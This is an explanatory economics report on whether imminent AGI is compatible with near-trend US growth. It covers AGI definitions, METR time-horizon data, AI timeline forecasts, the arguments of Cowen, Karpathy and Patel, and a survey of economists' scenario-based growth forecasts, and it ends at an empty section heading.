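# Can AGI Be Imminent While Economic Growth Stays Near Its Historical Trend?

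## What AGI, imminence and trend growth mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most kinds of human work, unlike earlier systems that could each do one narrow job, such as playing chess. Economic growth is the yearly increase in what a country produces, adjusted for inflation. In the United States, output per person has grown by an average of close to 2% a year since 1870. Some economists and AI researchers, including Tyler Cowen and Andrej Karpathy, expect AGI within a decade or believe it has already arrived, and also expect growth to continue at roughly its past rate.

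Critics doubt that AGI can be imminent while growth stays near its trend. Labour is the largest input to production, and its supply grows slowly, since it takes about twenty years to raise and train a worker. If a machine could do any worker's job, firms could add workers as fast as they could build machines. In his draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham argues that growth would then leave its historical range almost immediately. He is unsure how much of his disagreement with people like Cowen and Karpathy comes from different definitions of AGI, though a good deal of it probably does.

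### Definitions of AGI

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy defined AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at human level or better. He said that AGI meant this when he was at OpenAI in its early years, and that he has kept that definition. He complained that most other people have made a large concession by leaving out physical work and counting only work done at a computer. He guessed that such work, which could be done from home, makes up 10% to 20% of the economy, but said he did not know the real numbers.

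The economist Charles Jones uses a much bigger figure. In a calculation that the Conversable Economist blog describes, he supposes that AI replaces all cognitive labour and that this labour makes up half of all inputs to the economy. Karpathy counts only work that can be done from home, while Jones also includes cognitive work that can't, such as a surgeon deciding where to cut. Jones's figure is 2.5 to 5 times Karpathy's, so two people who both say "AI will do all knowledge work" may mean very different shares of the economy.

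Cunningham's definition, the strictest of these, requires AI that can do every task any human can do, including those that take rare skills, with a robot for the physical tasks. It leaves out cost, which matters a great deal for growth, since a robot plumber that cost a thousand dollars an hour to run would meet the definition but hardly anyone would use it.

In this report, full AGI means AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical work, at no more than the cost of human labor. Knowledge-work AGI means AI that can do whatever a person could do remotely at a computer, but not physical work.

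There are reasons to expect AI to take over physical work later than digital work. One is Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle most with what people find easy. Erdil and Barnett, then researchers at the institute Epoch AI, discussed it in a 2025 podcast. Almost everyone can handle objects competently, which suggests that the skill evolved over a very long time. Chess ability varies enormously between people, which suggests that evolution never selected for it, and computers mastered chess early. Barnett proposed assembling flat-pack furniture as a sensible test for a robot. Karpathy also expects physical work to be automated some time after digital work.

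### Growth rates, and gains that stop

Real gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year, adjusted for changes in prices. Trend growth is the long-run pace of real GDP growth, which in the US has been about 2% to 2.5% a year in recent decades. Output per head, which is real GDP divided by the population, grows more slowly than total GDP when the population is growing.

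The best argument for expecting growth to stay near its trend is that American growth has been so steady. Jones points out that the 2% average growth in income per person held through electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best ones of the early 1970s, yet growth did not speed up. One could reply that none of those inventions could do *every* job, so we can't tell from the record what would happen after one that could.

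Economists split growth into its sources with a simple sum. If capital (machines, buildings, software) earns a third of national income and labour earns two-thirds, then:

growth of output = TFP growth + ⅓ × growth of capital + ⅔ × growth of labour

TFP is total factor productivity, the output growth left over after the other two terms. Suppose that capital grows by 3% in a year, labour by 0.6% and output by 2.4%. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point and labour for 0.4, which leaves 1 point for TFP. That remainder includes better technology, better management and some measurement error. AI could raise growth through any of the three terms. It could raise TFP as a better tool, add to capital, or add to labour if it can stand in for a worker.

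Small differences between growth rates take much longer to show than large ones. The table gives the size of an economy that starts at 1.

| Growth per year | After 10 years | After 25 years | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.22 | 1.64 | 35 |
| 2.5% | 1.28 | 1.85 | 28 |
| 3.5% | 1.41 | 2.36 | 20 |
| 10% | 2.59 | 10.8 | 7.3 |
| 30% | 13.8 | 706 | 2.6 |

After ten years, an economy growing at 2.5% is only 5% larger than one growing at 2%. At 3.5%, it is 44% larger after twenty-five years, which would be a historic boom for a rich country. Cunningham interprets a survey of economists as predicting a gap of about this size, with rapid AI progress adding about 1.5 points to growth compared with slow progress. The 30% row is explosive growth, about ten times the modern pace. At that rate an economy would multiply about 700-fold in a generation, and nobody has seen a national economy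 do that. Most of the argument over AGI and growth is about whether growth will be closer to the rates at the top of this table or at the bottom.

A level gain is a one-time rise in output, while a growth gain is a lasting rise in how fast output grows. A level gain can look like a growth gain while it is arriving. Jones calculates that automating all cognitive labour would leave GDP 19% higher, a level gain he offers as an illustration rather than a forecast. If that gain arrived evenly over ten years, on top of 2% growth, the economy would grow at about 3.8% a year for a decade and then return to 2%. Spread over twenty-five years, the same gain would raise growth only to 2.7%. A growth gain of half a percentage point would take about 36 years to put the economy 19% ahead, but the lead would keep widening after that.

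So someone could expect both knowledge-work AGI and near-trend growth without contradiction, provided Jones's calculation is roughly right and the gain comes slowly. If automated researchers also sped up invention, that would add growth on top of the 19% gain.

### How soon AGI might arrive

"Imminent" has no agreed meaning. Some forecasters have 2027 in mind, and Karpathy put AGI about a decade away. Forecasters are also often dating different events, as the AI commentator Zvi points out in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

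The best-known evidence for early dates comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a human expert needs for each. For each model, it then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured in human working time, and a model may need far less.

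Horizons have doubled roughly every four months in recent years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, had reached 16 hours by May.

The 12-hour estimate has a wide confidence interval, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR (2026) had already acknowledged in January that few tasks remained that the newest models could not do. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims for current AI, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that software is only one kind of work. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and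 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart therefore does not mean that each step is equally difficult.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports the first results. The exponential trend continues for some abilities, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse where the work called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. This matters for growth because much well-paid work has no answer that a computer can check.

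Data from inside the AI companies give a lower estimate of current ability than benchmarks do. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update reported that its agents succeeded on 35% of real research tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. On tasks of two to four hours, they succeeded on 46%, up from 23%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that agents complete 80% of tasks lasting about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after a generous adjustment for badly posed tasks, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give lengths more than thirty times as long. Naam's comparison is strong evidence against reading METR's hours as a measure of ordinary work. It is weaker evidence that AGI is far off, because OpenAI's success rates roughly doubled or better in seven months.

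In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. In the November update, OpenAI described people as still central to its research.

A different METR study moved many forecasters this autumn. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not rule out anything from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. Outsiders cannot check this properly because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative. Naam also cites the economists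 Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration, while METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not.

In April, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that milestone, an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By August, the group had less confidence in METR's time horizons as a guide. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

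After the Anthropic study, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors. Their simpler extrapolations give dates for the superhuman researcher from July 2027 to mid-2028, so the conclusion does not depend on one method. But several of those methods start from the same METR estimate or from figures that AI companies report about themselves. Zvi, who also takes short timelines seriously, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027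 at somewhat under 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people giving these warnings as a small circle and says many of their premises remain hotly contested.

Karpathy expects a longer wait. He told Patel in October 2025 that it would take about a decade to build an agent one could hire like an employee or an intern. He thought the agents of that time lacked intelligence, could not use a computer well and did not remember what people told them. He based his estimate on intuition from about 15 years in the field watching how predictions turn out, and the remaining problems seem to him difficult but solvable. He made the estimate about a year before METR's study at Anthropic, and agents have improved a good deal since then.

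All these dates are for AI that can do AI research or white-collar work, not for full AGI, which would also include robots that can do a plumber's job at a plumber's price. So the version of AGI with the strongest evidence of being near conflicts less with trend growth than full AGI would.

People can also expect AGI and faster growth at different times. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Erdil's median forecast was about 30 years for AI that could do any remote job and about 35 years for US or world growth above 5% for a couple of years running. Barnett expected growth above 5% in 10 to 15 years. Even Barnett, the more bullish of the two, was only 70% to 80% sure that AI as good as people at everything, and cheap to run, would push growth above 30% a year.

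## Tyler Cowen and Andrej Karpathy on AGI with ordinary growth

Tyler Cowen thinks AGI arrived in April 2025, and he expects AI to add about half a percentage point a year to American growth. Andrej Karpathy thinks AGI is about a decade away, and he expects growth to continue as before. Cunningham groups both with Alex Imas and Seb Krier as people who seem to believe that the world could have AGI without changing drastically, though the four have less in common than this grouping suggests.

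### What Cowen calls AGI

Cowen is an economist at George Mason University and co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution. On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a language model that works through a problem in text before it answers. In a blog post that day, *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), Cowen wrote that he seriously thought o3 was AGI. His informal test was to ask it lots of questions, then ask yourself how much smarter you had expected AGI to be. He also wrote that AGI is "not much of a social event per se", because people will need a long time to learn to use it properly.

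Cowen soon added a note, which New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025) quotes. He wrote that o3 easily beats people on a vast range of topics, although it makes mistakes and simple questions can trick it. He did not mind if others declined to call it AGI.

Cowen's AGI is a machine that answers questions better than people do. That is not full AGI, since o3 could not fix a pipe or do most office jobs. Even OpenAI's much newer agents fail at most of the company's longer research tasks. Hardly anyone would expect o3 to transform the growth rate, so "AGI is here and growth is normal" is a fairly mild claim on Cowen's definition.

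Cowen and Karpathy both appealed to the "original" definition of AGI, but they can't have had the same definition in mind. TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2025), a summary of a July 2025 interview with him, reports that he thinks AGI already exists by the original definition. Three months later, Karpathy concluded that AGI by the original definition was a decade off.

### Why Cowen expects half a point

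Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, estimates that AI will raise annual growth by half a percentage point, and calls this "very much a guess". He wrote it two months before o3 came out, but he already doubted a boom in 2022, when the AI researcher Mohammad Bavarian suggested that US growth could rise from 2–3% to over 20% within ten years. Cowen disagreed in Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022). He pointed out that electricity and mass consumption transformed the world in the fifty years after 1870, and that he knew of no extreme growth figures from those years.

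One of Cowen's reasons is that much of the economy changes slowly whatever the technology. Government, nonprofits, higher education and large parts of health care make up about half of US GDP, according to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026), which summarises an interview from January. He expects AI to save people in these sectors some time without transforming what they produce.

He adds that slow sectors tend to take up a growing share of the economy, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. When factories become more productive they can pay higher wages, so hospitals and schools have to raise pay too or lose their staff, even if a nurse sees no more patients than before. Care and teaching then become more expensive relative to goods, but people keep buying them, so their share of spending rises. If AI makes the output of the efficient sectors cheaper still, those sectors will make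 up a shrinking share of the economy.

But a sluggish half of the economy isn't enough to explain Cowen's estimate of a half-point increase in growth. If that half gained nothing from AI and the other half grew ten points faster, total growth would still rise by about five points at first. For Cowen's estimate to hold, the responsive half would have to grow only about one point faster, or its share of spending would have to fall rapidly.

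Cowen's argument about human bottlenecks helps explain why the boost might be small. Suppose AI gives drug companies ten times as many good ideas. The US Food and Drug Administration would still approve drugs at its old pace, so approval would become the limit. Cowen also mentions workers who hate AI, firms that adopt it late, and energy shortages. He told The Economist that as AI gets stronger, the weaknesses of everything else become more of a constraint, and his examples included regulation, scarce data, sluggish institutions and human stupidity. Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) reproduces the passage.

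Cowen takes this further with the O-ring model, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. In some teams, the worst performer determines how much the whole team achieves. A basketball team with one poor defender will keep conceding points, because the other side can keep passing to the player he is meant to guard. Once AI is good enough, the humans will be the worst performers in the team, and a smarter model will add little. Cowen doubts that people would directly notice how much better a future o5 was than o3. He also observes that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, which suggests to him that more intelligence does not raise productivity dramatically. Cunningham answers that AGI would add workers, whatever their IQ.

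The O-ring argument depends on having a human in the team. Cowen makes an exception for specialised calculations that a machine can do without human collaborators. Full AGI would extend that exception to most of the economy, apart from work that laws or customers reserve for people. A firm staffed entirely by AIs would have no human workers to slow it down, though a regulator could still delay a new drug.

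Cowen also points out that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread. Although he expects AI to spread faster, he thinks this record should lower people's expectations. Like Jones, he notes that American growth has rarely strayed far from 2%. He admits he can't explain this well, but he warns anyone else who can't explain it against confidently predicting a very different number. Growth has been steady when averaged over long periods but much less so in single years, since output swung violently in the Depression and the Second World War.

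Critics usually reply with a growth model that treats AGI as extra labour. Cowen doesn't trust such models here because he thinks AI is partly labour, partly capital and partly total factor productivity. He compares it to "Star Trek technology" falling into the backyard, and asks how long people will take to fit it in with everything else they do. He may well be right, but without a model his own number is hard to defend too. His reasons support a forecast of slow growth, but they give little basis for estimating whether AI will add half a percentage point or three.

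His remaining evidence is market prices. In February 2025 he wrote that they did not imply any very rapid transformation. *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026) mentions that in September 2026 he was still challenging people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that one could invest in.

Cowen takes a weighted average of what people in the field tell him about the technology, and he says his growth forecast doesn't come from pessimism about the models. He is a useful test case because one can't dismiss his forecast as ignorance of what AI can do.

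He has not changed his mind in 2026. In the January interview, his central forecast was again half a point. He thought a full point was possible, which would do much to solve the US government's debt problem, but he would not make it his base case. According to the description of his May keynote, reproduced in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), human bottlenecks will limit AI's effect to raising growth from about 2% to about 2.5%. TBPN Digest's summary from July 2025 gives half a point *per quarter*, but this is almost certainly a slip, because it would come to about two points a year and contradicts everything else he has said on the subject.

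Cowen's estimate did not change between February 2025 and May 2026, although the models improved a great deal. His explanation, that better AI makes the other limits more restrictive, is consistent. But an estimate that barely responds to what AI can do is really an estimate about human institutions, and it could suddenly fail if AI no longer depended on them.

He writes that with compounding the world will be very different in a few decades, but an extra half a point of annual growth would take about 36 years to make the economy 19% larger than it would otherwise be. If the world does look very different by then, most of the difference will have to be in what people make and how they live, because the extra growth will have raised total output only modestly.

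### Why Karpathy expects the same 2%

Karpathy led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022. His views on growth come from his October 2025 interview with Patel, so they don't account for progress since then. He forecasts AGI in about a decade, which is "imminent" only in a loose sense. Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, quotes Karpathy's later remark that his timelines are five to ten times more pessimistic than those at a San Francisco AI house party, but still optimistic compared with those of AI sceptics.

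Karpathy considers AI a continuation of computing. Compilers, search engines and code editors have each helped engineers build better tools, and he sees a language model that helps write the next language model as part of the same process. He accepts the phrase "intelligence explosion" but thinks the explosion has been going on for decades and appears as GDP growth.

Karpathy used to expect AI to raise GDP, but he changed his mind after looking for the effect of computers and mobile phones in the growth figures and not finding it. Even the iPhone, which felt like a turning point, launched without an App Store and only gradually gained the features people now rely on. He concluded that new technologies spread so slowly that their effects average into the same exponential curve, and he expects the same of AI.

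Karpathy's prediction differs slightly from Cowen's. Cowen expects AI to add half a percentage point to trend growth, while Karpathy agreed with Patel's summary that AI would help to *keep* growth at 2%, as the internet did. Growth figures can't easily test Karpathy's prediction. If growth is still 2% in 2035, AI may have had no effect, or it may have offset a slowdown.

Karpathy also expects automation to come gradually. He imagines AI handling 80% of a call centre's volume while people handle the rest and supervise teams of five AIs. He recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that radiologists would disappear. Computers became very good at reading scans, but the profession has grown because the job also involves patients and a lot of messy context.

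Karpathy's time at Tesla shaped this view. In about 2014 a Waymo car gave him a perfect drive around Palo Alto, and he thought the technology was nearly ready, but more than a decade later he considers it unfinished. He describes the work as a "march of nines", in which going from 99% reliability to 99.9% takes as much effort as going from 90% to 99%. In five years his team got through two or three of these steps. He thinks serious software has the same problem, since a single error can expose the personal data of millions of people.

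The march of nines is a good reason to expect reliable AI to arrive later than impressive demonstrations suggest, but it doesn't help predict how fast the economy would grow after that.

Karpathy's guess that remote knowledge work is only 10% to 20% of the economy could also support a low growth forecast, although he didn't use it that way. He stressed that even this share is worth a few trillion dollars in the US. Zvi puts knowledge work at around 75% of economic value. He asked an AI model for a breakdown of US jobs, counted half of the mixed jobs as knowledge work, and assumed that knowledge work is worth about twice as much as other work. This estimate is rough, and like Jones's figure it includes thinking that nobody can do from home. So 75% is probably too high for the work a remote AI could take over, and Karpathy's figure may still be too low.

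### Patel's objections

Patel expects growth to "blow up", with a rate of around 20% in mind. He thinks earlier inventions are a poor guide because they made workers more productive, while true AGI would itself be a worker. He compares it to adding 10 billion people to the planet, and says every startup founder already complains of a shortage of talent.

Karpathy replied that computers were labour too. He said that they took over much of the information processing people used to do, that self-driving cars are now taking over driving, and that it has all been business as usual.

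Self-driving cars are a weak example. By Zvi's estimate, Waymo was giving about 250,000 rides a week in April 2025, compared with roughly 100 million rideshare trips and 2 billion car trips of all kinds in the US. An industry that small could not have shown up in GDP, whatever its long-run effect. Computers are a better example because they eliminated whole occupations. But displaced workers could move to tasks that computers couldn't do, and full AGI would leave no such tasks.

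When Karpathy said that AI would take time to spread, Patel compared AIs to skilled immigrants, who find jobs or start companies without anyone having to work out how to integrate them into the economy. He argued that hundreds of millions of AIs could do the same. This is a serious challenge to the argument that AI will spread slowly because electricity and the personal computer did. Those technologies spread slowly partly because people had to reorganise their work around them. A capable enough AI could do some of that reorganising itself, although it still couldn't grant itself a licence or make a hospital sign a contract.

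Patel cited Hong Kong and Shenzhen as evidence that very fast growth is possible. Both grew more than 10% a year for decades, when they had plenty of people and comparatively little capital. They could copy techniques and buy machines that richer economies had already developed. Their growth shows that an economy can expand at that pace without collapsing, but a country at the technological frontier has no more advanced economy to copy.

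Karpathy's main objection was that Patel assumed a sudden jump with no historical precedent. Patel cited the Industrial Revolution, when growth rose from about 0.2% a year to 2%. He added that no single invention caused it, and that someone living in 1770 or 1870 would not have noticed a decisive moment. Karpathy said he was suspicious of the records from before the Industrial Revolution and had no strong opinion. Patel has the stronger argument here, because a tenfold rise in growth would be a precedent even if it came gradually. But the two years he picked are a century apart, so the Industrial Revolution is a poor precedent for a quick rise.

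Neither Karpathy nor Patel had persuaded the other by the end. Karpathy had said he was "pretty willing to be convinced one way or another", and he finished by saying that it was hard to tell and that he didn't intuitively share Patel's view. People who cite him as confident that AGI will leave growth at 2% overstate his position.

Zvi accuses Karpathy of inconsistency for predicting both an "extremely vertical" exponential leading to a very foreign world and 2% growth. These predictions conflict less than they seem to, because growth of 2% a year multiplies output about 140-fold over 250 years, and on a linear scale that curve looks nearly vertical at the end even though the growth rate never changes. Zvi's objection about feedback is stronger. Karpathy accepts that AI will speed up the development of better AI, but he doesn't expect this to affect growth.

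### Which reasons would survive full AGI

Some of these reasons are about capability (what AI can do), and others are about adoption (how fast people start using it), bottlenecks (what limits output even when people use it) or measurement (what GDP records).

| Reason | Given by | Kind of claim | Would it apply to full AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, health care, education and nonprofits change slowly | Cowen | Adoption | Yes, while people control these sectors |
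| Regulation, energy and data limit the rest | Cowen | Bottleneck | Yes |
| The weakest human limits the team | Cowen | Bottleneck | Only where a human has to take part |
| New technology spreads slowly | Both | Adoption | For a time |
| AI continues computing, with no sudden jump | Karpathy | Capability | Doubtful, since no earlier computer could do every job |
| AI will keep failing at some tasks | Karpathy | Capability | No, by definition |
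| Computers and phones left no visible mark on GDP | Karpathy | Adoption, perhaps measurement | Only as a loose analogy |

The market prices and the long record of 2% growth are evidence about the outcome, but they don't explain what would hold growth down, so they don't fit any of these kinds.

Karpathy argues that computers and phones did not visibly raise GDP growth because they spread slowly. Another possible explanation is that GDP undercounts what people get from them, in which case measured growth could stay at 2% while life improved faster. Neither Karpathy nor Cowen relies on that argument.

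Karpathy's case relies heavily on claims about what AI will be able to do, while Cowen's makes none. Karpathy told Patel that people imagine having "God in a box", but that what they get will do some things and fail at others. This is a reasonable forecast, but it also implies that the AGI Patel was asking about won't arrive suddenly. Karpathy's own definition of AGI covers every economically valuable task, so by that definition he comes closer than Cowen to predicting full AGI with ordinary growth. But his argument mostly describes an economy that is still on the way to AGI.

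### Krier and Imas

Krier has worked on AI policy at Google DeepMind. Cunningham lists him as an example but gives no quotation or growth figure for him, so the listing is weak evidence that Krier expects growth near its trend.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call themselves extremely bullish on AI and say they think an explosion in its capabilities is already happening. Yet they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, but say that it carries enormous uncertainty and is not a forecast. That baseline is about twice the trend. After fifteen years at those rates, the economy would be 80% to 108% larger, compared with 45% at Cowen's 2.5% and 35% at a steady 2%.

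Unlike Cowen, the two economists take the growth models seriously. They show that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour, and say nothing in the theory rules it out. But they doubt the assumptions, all of which would have to hold at once. Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on what machines make, rather than shifting to goods that still need human workers or scarce materials. Somebody has to buy all the output, and firms have to invest to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value. And AI has to automate research well enough to make technology advance explosively.

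Full AGI would resolve part of this by definition, since machines could do every task that humans can. It would still be unclear how fast firms would adopt the machines, who would buy the output, and whether customers would still want a human teacher or therapist.

Moll and Imas have also bet money that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. The bet is cautious, since they would win even if growth reached 14%, far above the baseline they think reasonable.

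## What economists forecast, and what AI they assume

Most economists forecast less growth than Moll and Imas do. But a low forecast is evidence about AGI only if the forecaster had AGI in mind, and some of the best-known forecasts are based on AI much like today's.

### Forecasts for AI near its present ability

In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth, which comes to less than 1% over a decade. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) explains that he counted only the adoption he considered realistic in the near term. In his view, most of the tasks AI can currently affect are worth little, or AI can't yet do them reliably.

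The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects that AI will make GDP 1.5% larger by 2035 and 3.7% larger by 2075. The 2035 gain amounts to about 0.15 percentage points of extra growth a year for ten years. The 2075 gain, spread over half a century, would be almost impossible to see in annual growth figures.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate is much higher, at 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points of TFP growth a year. They started from a list of tasks that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could do with extra software. So economists who assume fairly similar AI can produce estimates that differ by a factor of seven or more, depending on how much work they think firms could profitably automate. Aghion and Bunel also expect the boost to be temporary unless AI automates the production of new ideas.

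None of these estimates is about AGI, so none of them predicts low growth with AGI. Acemoglu calculated his figure of 0.07 points for a much weaker technology, so it doesn't show that AGI would barely change growth. If AI keeps improving, estimates of this kind will turn out too low even if their economics is exactly right.

### How the survey worked

Karger, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Kuusela, of the Forecasting Research Institute, and their co-authors avoided this problem by describing the AI before asking about growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies and the rest in policy research.

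The survey took about eight hours on average. Karger and colleagues paid the economists and AI experts $100 an hour for between five and ten hours, and offered $500 prizes for the best written explanations. They did not pay for accurate forecasts, which would be hard to do because half the questions are about 2050.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes the 69 as "leading economists", which is a little generous. The researchers had tried to recruit a group of well-known economists, including Nobel laureates, but only two of the 69 came from that group. About 3% of all the experts they contacted finished the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. But most of them work on growth and technology, and 58% had at least 1,000 citations. When the researchers weighted the answers to correct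 for experience and location, the growth forecasts changed little.

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews like a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take a person a day. Some household robots can unload a dishwasher.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days and could replace nearly all of a firm's customer service staff. Robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can, but people still run the boardrooms.
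- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or even days, and no freelance software engineer can outperform it. Its agents can manage a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive.

Respondents then gave the odds that each scenario would best match reality, and forecast growth with and without assuming one of them. The researchers told them that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or social norms might delay its use. A capability counted only if AI could do the job as cheaply and reliably as humans do today.

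### Whether the scenarios describe AGI

The AI in the moderate scenario falls short even of knowledge-work AGI. It can manage a project for several days, but plenty of office work takes longer, and the scenario's automated laboratories still need human assistants. An economist can therefore expect ordinary growth in this scenario without expecting it after AGI.

The rapid scenario comes much closer to full AGI. Its AI can do research, write software, run companies and negotiate contracts, which is knowledge-work AGI or very nearly. It also has robots that can wash the dishes in any home in the world and fix any plumbing problems that come up as they do, faster and more reliably than most people. With the cost condition, this is almost the affordable robot plumber that full AGI requires. The main difference is that the AI surpasses people at *most* tasks, not all. The scenario mainly describes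 physical work in homes and advanced factories, so respondents had to decide for themselves whether AI could also build a bridge or nurse a patient.

Karger and colleagues found that respondents who did not take the description literally usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics than it described. Those respondents were forecasting growth after something like knowledge-work AGI.

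The scenarios also don't specify how many AI workers there would be. Robot plumbers that cost no more than human ones would change the economy very little if only a thousand existed.

### Growth in each scenario

The table gives the economists' average odds and their median forecasts of annual growth. The last row gives their unconditional forecast, for which they weighed all the scenarios themselves.

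| Scenario | Average odds | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Unconditional | | 2.5% | 2.5% |

At first sight, these economists seem to contradict themselves. They put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61.4% and still expect growth of 2.5%. But the numbers fit together if one weights the growth forecast for each scenario by its odds:

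0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

A weighted average of medians isn't exactly an overall median, but it is close enough for a check. For the late 2040s, the same calculation gives 2.6%, compared with the 2.5% the economists forecast. So the economists were consistent, and the reason they forecast ordinary growth isn't that they consider powerful AI unlikely. An economist who was certain of rapid progress and agreed with the median forecast for that scenario would still expect only 3.3% growth by 2030. Anything puzzling about their view is in the forecasts for each scenario.

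The economists' unconditional forecast of 2.5% growth is half a point above their forecast for slow AI progress, and that half point happens to match Cowen's estimate of what AI will add. The unconditional forecast is also higher than most of the others that Karger and colleagues compared it with. Eight of the nine government and private forecasts for growth to 2029 were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the only two they found for the late 2040s were 1.3% and 1.6%. Growth of 2.5% with an ageing population would therefore be a good result, though AI can't explain all of the gap between the economists' forecast and the others, because the economists expect 2.0% even if AI progress is slow.

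The 3.3% figure is a poor guide to growth after AGI because it covers the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, while the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. Even in the rapid scenario, most of those five years come before the most capable systems exist, and the first year was nearly over when the survey began. Given that timing, 3.3% is quite a bullish forecast.

The forecast for the late 2040s is a much better test. By 2045, businesses would have had 14 years to adopt the AI of the rapid scenario, and AI would have had the same time to improve. The median economist still expected growth of only 3.5% a year. Karger and colleagues calculate that this path would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than the unconditional forecast would. That would be an excellent quarter-century of growth, but the US economy grew faster without AI between 1951 and 1973, at about 4.1% a year.

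All the other groups expected more growth from rapid progress. The ranges in brackets run from the group's median 10th-percentile forecast to its median 90th-percentile forecast.

| Group | Unconditional, 2025–2029 | Rapid, 2025–2029 | Unconditional, 2045–2049 | Rapid, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% (1.2–5.5%) | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% (2.2–6.5%) | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
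| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% (2.0–6.0%) | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% (2.0–6.0%) | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

Even the AI experts' 5.3% is far below explosive growth, but it would double the economy in about 13 years instead of 28.

### The economy that economists have in mind

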